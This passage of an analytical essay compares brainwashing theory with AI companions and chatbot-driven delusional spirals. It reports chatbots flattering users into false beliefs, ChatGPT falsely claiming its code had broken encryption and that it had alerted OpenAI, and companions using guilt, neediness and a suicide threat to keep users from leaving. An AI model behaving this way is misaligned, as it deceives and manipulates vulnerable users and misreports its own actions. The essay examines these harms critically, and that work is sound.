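All eight signs come in degrees. Lifton warned against "facile comparisons" and noted that no environment is completely totalist, while many fairly moderate ones show some of the signs. When he described his work to teachers at an American women's college, one of them said the college was brainwashing its students too. He disagreed, but thought some university departments came close. His example was a graduate department whose head tolerates only one doctrine, so that students feel guilty for doubting it and reshape themselves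 to please him. In his view, this still differed from thought reform because the students could find another life outside the doctrine.

In a 1989 preface, Lifton reported that deprogrammers had been using the chapter with their captives and that cult leaders had been studying it, apparently to show that their groups did not fit. The criteria are a good guide to what to look for, but they have no thresholds, so no one can use them alone to determine when an intense group has become coercive.

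### Schein's three stages

The social psychologist Edgar Schein studied the same prisons and gave a less alarming account of how they worked. *Coercive Persuasion* (Schein, Schneier and Barker, 1961) drew on interviews with 15 American civilians, published memoirs and discussions with experts on China. It found no evidence that the Chinese had used Pavlov's research on conditioning, as popular accounts supposed, and rejected the idea that captors emptied a prisoner's mind and filled it with new beliefs. In its account, the prisoners were sane but had faced unusually intense and prolonged argument in a place they could not leave, and were in this sense "coerced into allowing themselves to be persuaded".

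Schein divided the process into three stages. In "unfreezing", the captors weaken whatever supports the prisoner's existing beliefs, such as contact with friends and confidence in his own innocence. In "changing", the prisoner finds a new way of seeing himself, usually by identifying with cellmates further along in their reform. In "refreezing", the new beliefs become stable as they come to fit the rest of his personality and the people around him confirm them.

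The third stage helps explain why so few of Lifton's Westerners stayed converted. *Coercive Persuasion* lists many factors that might affect the outcome, including how much support a released prisoner finds for the views he learned inside. Most found very little. The same three stages also describe deprogramming rather well, as Sylvia Buford's account of the breaking point and the change of allegiance shows. Deprogramming is therefore a form of thought reform under the theory that was supposed to justify it.

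Schein and his co-authors asked readers to treat their conclusions as hypotheses. They had chosen people who had experienced the full pressure of the prisons, which made sense for studying the process but was a poor way to learn how often it succeeded. They nevertheless suggested that the model might apply to anyone "constrained by physical, social or psychological forces from leaving the influencing situation". Because this wording included social and psychological forces, later writers could apply the model to groups without walls or guards.

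### From prisoners to recruits

The two most prominent of these writers were Margaret Singer, a clinical psychologist who had worked with Schein on prisoners returning from the Korean War, and Richard Ofshe, a social psychologist. They made their case in *Attacks on Peripheral versus Central Elements of Self* (Ofshe and Singer, 1986), an article in a journal run by critics of cults. They accepted that new religions, therapy communes and self-improvement groups could not order anyone to attend or use state power to punish those who refused, but argued that these groups made people dependent instead.

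Recruitment starts from something the recruit already wants, such as a cure, a career or a spiritual life. Members then give her a lot of affection, and she agrees to a series of requests, each a little larger than the last. She may move into the group's housing, take a job in its business, leave school or hand over her savings. Her old friendships fade, if only because she no longer has time for them. If the group threatens to expel her at this point, she stands to lose her home, her income and everyone she is close to.

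Ofshe and Singer also claimed that the newer groups could be more powerful than the Chinese programmes. In their account, the Chinese programmes had mostly attacked "peripheral" parts of the self, such as political opinions and social position, while the newer groups attacked "central" ones, including family relationships, sexual history and a person's confidence in her own perceptions.

This argument depends on the inference that force was never what made thought reform work. Ofshe and Singer supported it with reports that emotional breakdowns were most common at China's revolutionary universities, where students usually enrolled voluntarily and group criticism sessions did not follow a period of physical abuse. If students could have this effect on one another without violence, perhaps members of a commune in California could too.

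The evidence for this is thin, as they partly conceded. Nobody had published rates of breakdown. Many people who took part in reform outside the prisons also knew they could be imprisoned for resisting, so force may have played a part even when there was no violence in the room. And a breakdown shows that the pressure hurt the student, but not that it changed what he believed, still less that it left him unable to refuse.

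Being dependent is also different from having one's judgment overpowered. A woman who stays in a commune because leaving would mean losing her home, her job and all her friends may be reasoning well about bad options. Someone who wants to help could offer her a room and some money, and would not need to treat her refusals as signs of impaired judgment.

Other scholars attacked the evidence more broadly. In 1977 the law professor Richard Delgado proposed that courts hold hearings, without the convert present, on whether to confine her for 30 days of deprogramming. In *The Fact Pattern Behind the Deprogramming Controversy*, Dick Anthony examined Delgado's sources. They included a popular book by journalists, magazine exposés, often unsworn testimony to a Vermont senate committee, and an article by a doctor whose son had joined the Hare Krishnas and been abducted twice by deprogrammers. They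 included almost no studies from reputable social science journals. Anthony was promoting his own remedy, a programme of voluntary counselling, but his complaint about the sources is easy to check and does not depend on his motives.

### Barker's figures on recruitment

If a group's techniques overpower judgment, most people exposed to them should join. The British sociologist Eileen Barker checked this for the Unification Church, whose members the press called Moonies, in *The Making of a Moonie* (1984). She followed up about a thousand people who had attended the church's residential workshops in the London area in 1979. Around 90% had no further involvement. About 8% joined for more than a week, and fewer than 4% were still members two years later.

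These numbers refute the claim that the workshops were irresistible. They are also hard to reconcile with how deprogrammers chose their targets, since Patrick concluded from membership alone that someone had lost the ability to choose. Most of Barker's recruits who joined left without anyone abducting them, so they evidently kept the ability to leave.

Even with a low success rate, the workshops could have had an improper effect on some people. A fraudulent letter is still a fraud if it deceives only one reader in a hundred. The 4% who joined may have been unusually susceptible to pressure, or they may have found what they were looking for. The attrition figures fit both explanations equally well. To tell them apart, a researcher would need a measure of how the joiners reasoned that did not treat joining itself as evidence of bad reasoning. The figures also come from one church in one city,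 and recruiters elsewhere may have been more aggressive or less honest.

Before Barker's study, someone who wanted to intervene could point to a group's methods and ask others to assume that they had worked. Since then, the burden of proof has been on anyone who assumes the methods worked on a particular member, and meeting it takes evidence about that member.

### The APA report and the Molko brief

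The American Psychological Association was involved on both sides of the dispute. In 1983 it asked Singer to chair a task force on deceptive and indirect techniques of persuasion and control. The six members included Michael Langone of the American Family Foundation, an organisation critical of cults. They finished their report in November 1986.

The American Psychological Association argued against Singer in court before it had ruled on the report. David Molko and Tracy Leal, two former members of the Unification Church, were suing the church in California, and Singer was one of their two experts. Molko and Leal conceded that nobody had used force or threats to keep them in the church, but claimed that its manipulation had deprived them of their free will. On February 10, 1987, the association and 23 scholars, including Barker, submitted a brief urging the California Supreme Court to exclude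 the expert testimony.

The signatories objected that Singer and her fellow expert, the psychiatrist Samuel Benson, relied on unverifiable data and on sources who were not impartial, and had not shown that the church caused the harms they found in former members. The brief is most effective on the question of what the coercion consisted of. One apparently crucial feature was "excessive affection, flattery and good will". Others included prayer, lectures, singing, hiking and discussions of guilt. The signatories concluded that the theory was a negative judgment of the church's religion, presented as science.

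Six weeks later, on March 24, the association asked to withdraw its name because its own task force's work was still under consideration. The 23 scholars stayed on the brief. In 1988 the court allowed part of the former members' case to go to trial.

On May 11, 1987, the association's Board of Social and Ethical Responsibility for Psychology rejected the task force's report, saying that it lacked "scientific rigor" and an evenhanded approach. The board enclosed letters from two outside reviewers. Benjamin Beit-Hallahmi of the University of Haifa wrote that "brainwashing" was a sensational label that explained nothing. Jeffrey Fisher thought that some of the reasoning was almost ridiculous and that the report itself seemed to use deceptive techniques of persuasion. Yet the board said at the end of its memorandum that it did not have enough information to take a position on the issue.

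Critics of the theory take these events to mean that the profession rejected it. They also cite a 1989 memorandum in which the association said it had left the Molko case for procedural reasons and had never found the brief inaccurate. CESNUR, an Italian research centre that tends to defend new religions, has published these documents, and its account supports the critics' view. Defenders of the theory cite the board's last sentence and the withdrawn signature as evidence that the association rejected one report but left open whether the theory is valid.

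The defenders have the better reading of the memorandum, since a weak report can argue for a true theory. Their position is awkward, though, because Singer and Ofshe themselves treated the decision as more than a judgment on the report. In 1992 they sued the association, the American Sociological Association and a number of scholars, and their lawyer described the board's decision as a rejection of the theory's scientific validity. They lost, and a judge ordered them to pay $80,000 in legal fees. Even if the theory's validity remains an open question, that does little to justify intervention. A family that wants to override an adult's refusal needs positive evidence for the theory.

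### The Fishman ruling

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California reached a similar position in *US v. Fishman* (1990), which later courts have often cited. Prosecutors had charged Steven Fishman with eleven counts of mail fraud for obtaining settlement money from shareholder lawsuits between 1983 and 1988. He planned to plead insanity and argue that the Church of Scientology had brainwashed him.

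Singer was going to testify that Fishman had been odd and extremely suggestible long before he met any Scientologists, and that the church's techniques had then helped draw him into a delusional world for at least five years. Ofshe was going to describe those techniques and conclude that Fishman had been little more than a clerk or a fall guy in the church's scheme. The prosecutors replied that Fishman had joined only in 1986, after most of the alleged offences, but Fishman said he had joined in 1979. If the prosecutors were right, thought reform could not explain most of the alleged offences, even if the theory was correct.

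Judge Lowell Jensen applied the *Frye* test, which required scientific testimony to be generally accepted in its field. He rejected the prosecutors' claim that Lifton and Schein had considered physical force essential, and noted that both had recognised a continuum of coercion. (He also wrongly described their books as studies of American prisoners of war; both were about civilians.) But he excluded Singer and Ofshe's theory about religious cults, noting that neither the American Psychological Association nor the American Sociological Association had endorsed it. He barred Ofshe from testifying but allowed Singer to give her opinion of Fishman's state of mind at the time of the offences.

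That distinction is useful outside the courtroom. A psychologist can use methods her profession accepts to find that a man is delusional, without any theory of who caused the delusion. Omar's doctor could diagnose mania in the same way.

*Fishman* shows that experts did not generally accept the theory in 1990, not that the theory is false. The ruling would probably have been the same even after 1993, when the Supreme Court replaced the *Frye* test in federal courts with one that doesn't require general acceptance. In 1988 a federal appeals court considered similar testimony about Transcendental Meditation under a looser standard, which required only a "significant following" among scientists, and found that nobody had shown even that.

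### Zablocki's defence

The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki tried to rescue the idea in the late 1990s. He complained that scholars of religion had blacklisted the concept without testing it, and he proposed a narrower version. In his view, brainwashing explains how groups keep some of their members and has little to do with how they recruit them. A group that succeeds changes a member so thoroughly that leaving seems unbearable, even when she is unhappy and nobody is physically stopping her. He called this raising the "exit costs". He thought it happened only to a minority, whom leaders could then trust to act for the group without supervision, and he denied that it took away anyone's free will. Janja Lalich, a sociologist who had once belonged to a radical political group, later made the related argument that members make real choices, but only among the few options the group has left them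 able to imagine.

Barker's figures on workshops don't contradict this version, because it doesn't predict how many visitors will join. Her figures on staying are more of a problem, since more than half of those who joined had left within two years. Zablocki could answer that his theory concerns only a committed core. But then researchers need a way to identify the core before they know who will stay, or the theory will fit any result.

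Leaving a marriage, the priesthood or a family business, like leaving a cult, can mean losing a home, friends and a sense of who one is. The prospect of these losses explains why people remain in situations they dislike, but it doesn't show that a person who says she wants to stay is wrong about what she wants.

The narrower theory suggests that interveners should avoid deprogramming. If leaving is the hard part, the obvious remedy is to make it easier, for instance by keeping in touch and having a spare bed ready. Lifton's follow-up visits also count against deprogramming. Most of the Westerners he studied recovered their own views after they got out, with time and ordinary company, and without being confined again.

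### Applying the criteria to chatbots

Singer's account applies most closely to chatbots where it emphasises affection and flattery, the part that the signatories of the Molko brief found hardest to regard as coercion. *Extreme Influence*, an encyclopedia article, names four mechanisms common to the early programmes: attacks on a person's stable sense of self, pressure from a peer group, emotional bonds with controllers and peers, and control over communication. An ordinary AI companion offers something like the emotional bonds but none of the other three. Lifton's eight criteria allow a finer comparison.

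Confession, as Lifton described it, fits AI companions only loosely. People tell companions things they tell nobody else, but Lifton's subjects had to confess to crimes they had not committed, in front of people who used the confessions against them. A private talk with a chatbot is more like keeping a diary, except that a company may keep a copy. That justifies concern about privacy but is weak evidence that the user can no longer reason.

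Lifton's criterion of loaded language fits some AI relationships. Long conversations can produce a private vocabulary, and people drawn to spiralism, the chatbot-inspired mysticism, seem to share one. Lifton thought that every group develops such language to some extent, and most couples do too. The test is whether a phrase stops the person from thinking. A pet name doesn't, but repeating "They aren't ready to understand this" whenever a friend raises a doubt might.

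A chatbot can have the same effect as mystical manipulation without anyone intending it. When Micky Small went to the beach to meet a soulmate, the promise must have seemed to come from somewhere beyond her, as Lifton's "planned spontaneity" is supposed to, yet there is no sign that anyone had planned it. The directors of thought reform staged experiences for a cause they believed in. A company that tunes a chatbot to keep people talking also plans something, but it wants their business and usually doesn't know which users will come to believe they have a mission. This difference in intention matters a great deal for blame, but perhaps less for how well the user can judge what is happening to her.

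The "sacred science" combines reverence with a doctrine that nobody may question, and chatbots match only the reverence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, describes users who treated the AI as an authority with dominant control over them and adopted submissive titles, in exchanges that sometimes ran past a hundred messages. Other users asked for complete romantic messages, including instructions to wait three or four hours before sending them, then sent them with little or no change and immediately came back for the next one. This is real deference, and it may be as deep as some disciples'. But nobody punishes a user who disobeys, and a chatbot has no fixed creed and will often argue the opposite position if the user asks.

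In thought reform the prisoner had to change until he fitted the doctrine, whereas a sycophantic chatbot adjusts to the user. A delusional spiral is the exception. Suppose Daniel's bank warns him about the money he is spending to free his chatbot, and the chatbot replies that banks are afraid of conscious machines. The doctrine then overrides his own experience, much as Lifton described. But Daniel supplied much of the doctrine himself, which makes it harder to treat as something foreign that others may remove.

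Lifton's demand for purity hardly fits chatbots. His subjects lived with constant accusations and were ashamed of ordinary human failings. A designer could build a companion that shames its users, but the common complaint about current chatbots is that they approve of too much.

Lifton meant "the dispensing of existence" almost literally. Chinese courts sentenced some political offenders to be executed in two years unless they had made real progress in their reform. No chatbot has such power over a user. A conversation may portray relatives as people who don't count because they don't understand, which is a much weaker version of the same idea. More often, the companion's existence is at stake, because a company can end it with an update.

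The remaining feature, milieu control, is mostly absent, though Lifton considered it the most basic and thought all the others depended on it. Ruth can telephone her children, Daniel can read what sceptics have written about machine consciousness, and both can close the app. A few users in the Elon survey said their chatbots sometimes discouraged them from talking to others, but that is influence, well short of control. There are two exceptions. A person may withdraw until she hears from nearly no one but the companion, which has some of the effects of a closed environment even though nobody has imposed one. Or someone else may close off her environment, such as an abusive partner or a group that allows its members to consult only its own chatbot. The partner or group is then controlling her, with the chatbot as one of the tools.

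Most users are therefore in a more open situation than the students in Lifton's graduate department, who had careers to lose. Zablocki's version of the theory would focus on what makes leaving hard. For many people with AI partners, the main difficulty is grief, which can be severe. But distress at losing someone is part of attachment. A widow's grief is not evidence that her husband had overpowered her judgment, and Ruth's fear of losing her companion is not evidence that it has overpowered hers.

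## What AI relationships do to beliefs and attachments

Chatbot conversations leave transcripts, so researchers can test more directly than they could in a commune whether a relationship bypassed someone's judgment. Their work points to five features of chatbots that might change a user: ready agreement, constant availability, memory, expressions of need and resistance to goodbyes. But much of the evidence describes only what chatbots wrote, which doesn't show how it affected users.

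### Agreement

Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like praise, so chatbots can learn to flatter them. Dohnány and colleagues argue in *Nature Mental Health* that this flattery and the user's own biases can reinforce each other. A user might mention a vague suspicion, and the chatbot agrees. The user then returns with a bolder version, and the chatbot agrees again. The paper's computer simulations show that such a loop can amplify a belief, but not how often this happens in real life.

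Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, examined 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 people who had reportedly suffered psychological harm. An AI model labelled every message, and its labels matched those of human reviewers about 78% of the time on a sample of 560. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages. The paper gives the overall share of sycophantic messages as more than 70% in one place and more than 80% in another, but it counts summarising what the user has just said as sycophancy, and good listeners do that too.

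The researchers left out logs with no sign of delusion and had no comparison group, so their study shows that flattery is common in delusional spirals but not how common it is among users who stay well. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The logs from its successor, GPT-5, also contained sycophancy and delusions, though too few people had used it for a proper comparison.

A far larger study suggests that serious cases are rare. For *Who's in Charge?*, Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic and three co-authors used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would leave the user with false beliefs, or with value judgments or actions at odds with their own values. The most common severe risk, that of false beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300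 conversations (0.076%). Claude usually created this risk by endorsing what the user already suspected, such as a plot by relatives or colleagues, and seldom by making something up.

In 0.048% of conversations, the transcript showed signs that the user had adopted a false belief. The true figure could well be higher, because this is a share of conversations, not of people, and a belief that grows over several weeks is hard to spot in a single chat.

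In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were also above average when the user had adopted a false belief, but well below average when the user had acted against their own values, because those transcripts often included regret. People can't regret a false belief while they still hold it, so a user's satisfaction is very weak evidence that the chatbot told them the truth.

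### Availability and memory

*How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) points out that AI companions are available day and night at little or no cost, and that users need not worry about annoying them. This must appeal to people who lie awake at night or feel like a burden to friends. But a companion that never gets annoyed also removes a check on bad ideas, because a friend's impatience at hearing the same theory again and again is a hint that something may be wrong with it.

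An AI companion's memory can deepen a user's attachment. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people who had dated AI companions as young adults, most of whom also shared excerpts from their chats. One woman said her companion would mention a small detail she had told him days earlier, which made her feel that he genuinely cared. Her inference would be sensible with a person, since people forget most of what they hear, but remembering a detail is much weaker evidence of care in software that stores the conversation.

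A chatbot's memory can also carry a mistake from one conversation into the next. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, notes that reports of delusional chats seemed to increase after ChatGPT gained the ability to draw on earlier conversations in February 2025. The timing is weak evidence that memory was the cause, because OpenAI also released an unusually flattering update that April. But the effect is plausible, since someone who opens a new chat to get a second opinion may get the same answer if the chatbot draws on the earlier conversation.

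### Expressed need and goodbyes

In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) argues that bonds with AI companions are attachments in the full psychological sense. Users seek closeness and comfort from the companion and also draw confidence from it for other parts of their lives, though there is less evidence for the latter. In one survey he describes, users of the companion app Replika felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, while ChatGPT users ranked the chatbot below all their human relationships.

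His more original claim is that a companion that says it is lonely appeals to people's impulse to protect anyone who seems distressed. A user who leaves then loses a source of comfort and also seems to abandon someone in need. De Freitas hypothesizes that some users withdraw from other people because they give the companion care that their friends would otherwise receive. He proposes testing whether guilt about leaving predicts withdrawal even after controlling for how much comfort the user gets.

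Chen and Hiniker found many such appeals. One companion repeatedly asked a woman whether she really loved him. When a student said he was tired of studying, his companion replied that it wondered if he would stop talking to it once his life improved. Another participant said arguments with her AI boyfriend quickly used up her free messages, so she had to pay to make up with him. In the worst case, a companion threatened suicide when a woman tried to end the relationship. The threat frightened her even though she knew the companion was not a real person.

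These are anecdotes from a small group, some of whom had posted publicly about their relationships. But an audit that De Freitas co-wrote found emotional manipulation when users said goodbye on all five major companion platforms it examined. Some companions complained of neglect, and one described grabbing the user's wrist. In a sample of the general population, these tactics made people stay significantly longer.

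Six of Chen and Hiniker's 16 participants had ended their relationships with AI companions, including a woman whose companion had threatened suicide. She is now afraid to try another. Another participant wanted to quit his app but kept going back because the characters seemed so lifelike.

Guilt can also arise without any false belief. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) points out that relationships with companions have no natural endpoint, and reproduces a post by a Replika user who was troubled by this. The user knew the companion was a program, but wanted to be sure it would be all right if the two of them could no longer talk.

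Some evidence suggests that users notice when a chatbot steers them and push back. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) had 22 adults talk for a month with a chatbot called Day, whose conversational goals the researchers kept secret. Participants set boundaries, and control of the conversation passed back and forth between them and Day. Some felt pushed when Day kept asking for more on one subject. When the researchers revealed Day's goals, some participants felt empowered, while others were disenchanted to learn that it had been steering the conversation. However, Day was a research project, and the researchers were not selling subscriptions to it.

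### Allan Brooks's three weeks

Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old recruiter near Toronto, spent 300 hours talking to ChatGPT over 21 days in May 2025. He had no history of mental illness. He had used the chatbot for years, for recipes and for advice during his divorce, and had come to trust it.

Brooks's spiral began after his eight-year-old son showed him a video about pi. He asked ChatGPT to explain the number, then remarked that current ways of modelling the world seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional universe. ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript, thought ChatGPT's replies turned from accurate to flattering at that point. By midnight, eight hours after his first question, Brooks was asking whether he sounded delusional. ChatGPT told him he was "not even remotely crazy" and listed people without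 formal degrees who had changed the world.

Over the next few days, Brooks and ChatGPT, which he named Lawrence, developed a supposed new mathematics. Brooks wanted proof, so ChatGPT at first wrote real programs to break encryption. When these made little progress, it falsely claimed they had worked. Brooks believed that being able to break encryption put the world's security in danger, so he wrote to security experts and government agencies, including the US National Security Agency, using messages the chatbot had drafted. Almost nobody answered. ChatGPT told him the silence was a sign of how serious his findings were, and that at least one security agency was probably watching him.

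Brooks skipped meals, slept less and smoked more cannabis. His friends worried, but some of them believed it too, and his best friend was a little jealous. He asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and each time it reassured him.

Brooks stopped believing the story after he checked it with another chatbot. Still puzzled that no expert would reply, he described the whole story to Gemini, the Google chatbot he used at work, which put the chance of its being true at close to zero. He confronted ChatGPT, which eventually admitted that the story was false. Gemini's answer probably depended partly on his having presented the story all at once, without the weeks of build-up. When the reporters gave Gemini and Claude excerpts from the middle of the ChatGPT conversation to continue, both encouraged Brooks much as ChatGPT had.

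ChatGPT then told Brooks that it had reported the episode to OpenAI for human review, which it had no ability to do. Adler found that when Brooks contacted OpenAI himself, support staff responded with advice about changing the chatbot's settings. He also found that OpenAI's safety tools had flagged many of ChatGPT's messages, but he told Fortune that nothing had connected those flags to a response (Nolan (2025), *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*). OpenAI replied that Brooks had used an earlier version and that it had since improved how ChatGPT responds to people in distress.

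Experts disagree about whether Brooks was ill. Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chat, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features and thought his cannabis use had contributed. Brooks said he had smoked for decades without trouble, and the therapist he began seeing in July did not think he had been psychotic or clinically delusional. Psychiatry's diagnostic manual defines delusions as fixed beliefs that contrary evidence doesn't change. Brooks changed his mind soon after he saw contrary evidence, which favours the therapist's view, although Vasan had read much of the conversation itself and did not have to rely on a patient's recollection.

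### Spiralism

Brooks came up with his belief in conversation with ChatGPT. Spiralism, the pattern of mystical beliefs about AI that Adele Lopez documented, is stranger because people in separate conversations arrived at similar ideas.

Moore and colleagues don't use the term, but their logs show how such beliefs can develop. All 19 participants repeatedly discussed awakening, consciousness or similar themes with a chatbot. One asked for a ritual message that would preserve the chatbot's personality, then pasted it into successive conversations, refining it along the way. The chatbot announced "emergent behavior" and credited the user with building a form of consciousness. The user took the personality's return as a sign that it had survived, although the user had supplied it each time by pasting in the message. Another participant tried to found a church and wrote at length as a prophet.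 *Who's in Charge?* describes a group of conversations in which Claude confirmed users' claims to be prophets or divine beings.

Chatbots learned from overlapping collections of text, full of science fiction and mysticism, so they probably produce the same images when asked about their inner lives. That would explain the shared themes without assuming a hidden religion inside the models.

Some spiralist claims are easy to test. If a personality appears only after the user pastes in its description, a simpler explanation than awakening is that the model is following the description.

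### Handing over decisions

Some people let a chatbot decide for them without believing anything odd about it. *Who's in Charge?* describes users who asked whether to shower or eat first, and one who said, "I can't think for myself." In about 50 instances, people sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted or coached them on, then regretted it. "It wasn't me," one wrote. Severe delegation of this kind appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate risk of some form of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

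The chatbots rarely took these decisions away from users, who usually asked to be told what to do. Sharma and his co-authors don't treat such deference as harmful in itself, and they compare losing some skills to forgetting how to navigate by the stars once one has GPS. They think deference becomes harmful when people act against their own values. The person who wrote "it wasn't me" probably did so, but a widower who lets Claude write all his letters to the tax office may be delegating sensibly.

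When an AI drafts a message for someone, she still has to send it and may change her mind first. An agent with access to her email or bank account can remove that pause, so she may learn of a decision only after it has taken effect. She has then lost some control over her actions, even if her beliefs haven't changed. A setting that requires her approval would restore most of that control.

### Benefits and trials

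Many people benefit from AI companions. In experiments by De Freitas and his colleagues, talking to one relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or keeping a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. This seemed to be mainly because people felt heard. The relief recurred over a week of daily use but didn't build up. In another study, 3% of Replika users said the app had helped stop them from killing themselves, which would be a major benefit even if only some of them were right.

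Trials of chatbots designed for mental health also look encouraging. College students who used a wellness companion for six weeks reported better wellbeing and felt more connected to their university than students without it. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which a therapy chatbot reduced symptoms among adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders. That trial compared the chatbot with a waiting list, so some of the gain may have come simply from receiving attention.

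Chatbots do worse when they are compared with people. In one trial, texting every day with a randomly chosen peer reduced loneliness more than texting with a supportive chatbot. De Freitas objects that the human pairs had first met briefly in person and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier chats. Chen and Hiniker cite a 2026 randomised trial by Jiaming Jiang and colleagues that found an AI companion took time and energy away from some people's human relationships.

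The effects also depend on how the user sees the chatbot and on its design. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, found that the degree to which people saw a companion as humanlike helped explain its effect on their social lives. The largest trial, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to models that sought a relationship more or less strongly. Participants talked with their model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In a second trial, 1,506 people had a single conversation. The effects varied with the strength of the relationship-seeking and the amount of exposure.

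Random assignment makes these trials the best evidence on how companions affect typical users, but they are much less informative about delusional spirals. Participants in the UK trial talked to the AI for at most about three hours over the month, less than Brooks did in an average day. It would be unethical to run a trial that assigned people to an experience like his.

### Cause or consequence

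Outside the trials, researchers mostly have correlations. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that sustained companionship predicted less contact with people and, through that, lower wellbeing. This could be because companions crowded out friends, or because people lost their friends first and then turned to a companion. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) reviews research in which companions eased the loneliness of isolated people, while heavy, dependent use could make it worse, especially for those with little human support. The same person could experience both effects at different times. De Freitas singles out a four-week trial and a year-long survey as the strongest evidence that companions replace human contact, but neither had a comparison group without AI.

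The same problem affects studies of how chatbots hold people's attention. Moore and colleagues found that conversations went on more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest. Romantic messages may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed may turn romantic. Chatbots were also far more likely to express romantic interest just after the user did, which suggests that users often expressed it first.

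The best guess is that chatbots can trigger or worsen psychosis in people who are already vulnerable. In Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, Stevie Chancellor, a computer scientist who worked on the chat-log study, says that AI can start the downward spiral but does not create the biological conditions for it. Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old with bipolar and schizoaffective disorders, came to believe that OpenAI had killed a conscious being inside ChatGPT. Police shot him dead in April 2025 after he reportedly charged at them with a knife. He was ill before he used the chatbot, but ChatGPT at first seemed to encourage his anger. Brooks had no such history, so a known diagnosis can't be the whole explanation.

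These effects are hard to study because the conversations are private. *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) describes a team at Carnegie Mellon University that is using court documents and simulated users because it has little access to real chats. Court documents overrepresent disastrous cases, and companion forums overrepresent devoted users.

A family may be able to help without knowing whether the AI companion caused the person's loneliness. But if the loneliness came first, taking away the companion would leave the person still lonely and without one of the few things that eased it.

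### Where judgment is bypassed

Among changes of belief, Brooks's case is the clearest example of improper influence. ChatGPT kept giving him false results when he checked. This was closer to fraud than to destroying his ability to reason, because he reached the right answer once he had an accurate source. Exhaustion may also have weakened his judgment, but he still judged well enough to consult Gemini.

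The clearest example involving attachment is an AI's appeal to guilt when a user tries to leave. The appeal gives her no information about whether the relationship is good for her, and it triggers an impulse that evolved for creatures who could really suffer from neglect. But she can feel guilty and still leave, much as people leave manipulative human partners.

Severe dependence is harder to classify. Someone who can't choose between showering and eating has a serious problem making decisions, but we can't tell from a transcript whether the chatbot caused the problem or the person was already anxious and sought out a chatbot. Accepting advice, enjoying praise and being persuaded by a bad argument are ordinary, and most people do all three without chatbots.

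Love for an AI companion usually looks like ordinary affection. Ruth feels heard by hers, as the people in De Freitas's experiments did, and has grown attached to something that comforts her. If her companion started begging her not to visit her children, that pressure would be a reason for concern, but her fondness for it would still not be a delusion.

A rough test is to tell the person how the influence works, let her consult a source outside the conversation, and see whether the belief or attachment survives. Brooks's belief collapsed, whereas the Replika user went on caring about a companion they knew was a program. Daniel's family could start by asking him to show his plan to free the chatbot to a fresh AI system or, better, an engineer. The test can't settle every case, because a manipulated belief may become too entrenched for new information to change. If Omar is too ill to take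 in evidence, his illness is the reason to act. But where the chatbot's influence is easiest to prove, as it was with Brooks, an honest second opinion may be enough to undo it without confining anyone.

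## Is the changed belief still the person's own?

Allan Brooks dropped his theory after an honest second opinion, so nobody had to decide whether it had been his own. Ruth and Daniel are harder cases because Ruth still loves her companion, Daniel still believes that his chatbot is conscious, and both would turn down help. The second premise of the argument for intervening is that relatives may discount the belief or attachment, and the refusal of help, because these are not the person's own.

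Philosophers treat this as a question about autonomy, which means governing one's life by beliefs and desires that are one's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) distinguishes competency conditions from authenticity conditions. Competency conditions cover abilities such as reasoning and self-control, and are related to the legal idea of capacity. Authenticity conditions concern whether the desires a person acts on are her own, which is the subject of the second premise. The entry also distinguishes basic autonomy from an ideal that perhaps nobody reaches. Most adults must have basic autonomy if it is to protect them from interference. An intervener therefore has to show that someone lacks basic autonomy, not just that she falls short of the ideal.

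### Endorsement on reflection

Harry Frankfurt's 1971 account starts from the fact that people have desires about their desires. As Cyr explains in *Carving a Life from Legacy* (2018), a woman may have first-order desires to rest and to exercise, and a second-order desire to act on the desire to exercise. Her "will" is whichever first-order desire moves her to act. Her will is free if she is free to make it the one she wants. An addict who takes a drug while wishing he would not act on his craving does not have the will he wants.

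*The Concept of Autonomy* (Dworkin, 1981) similarly holds that a person is autonomous only when he identifies with the influences that motivate him and makes them his own, and when this identification meets certain procedural constraints. *Personal Autonomy* (Vice, 1999) quotes a later wording of Dworkin's, in which outside influence must not make the process of identification "in some way alien to the individual".

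Ruth passes Frankfurt's test easily, since she loves her companion and is glad that she does. Daniel passes too, because he wants to free the chatbot and would think less of himself if he lost the courage to do it. Dworkin's procedural condition makes his case less certain. If Daniel examines his devotion by asking the chatbot whether it is admirable, the chatbot is shaping the reflection that should check its influence.

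These accounts give little support for overriding a refusal of help. The people who fail Frankfurt's test are mostly those who want to be rid of their attachment, like the young adults who told Chen and Hiniker that their AI romance felt like a drug they could not quit. Many of them would accept help. Someone who is content with the attachment and refuses help usually passes the test.

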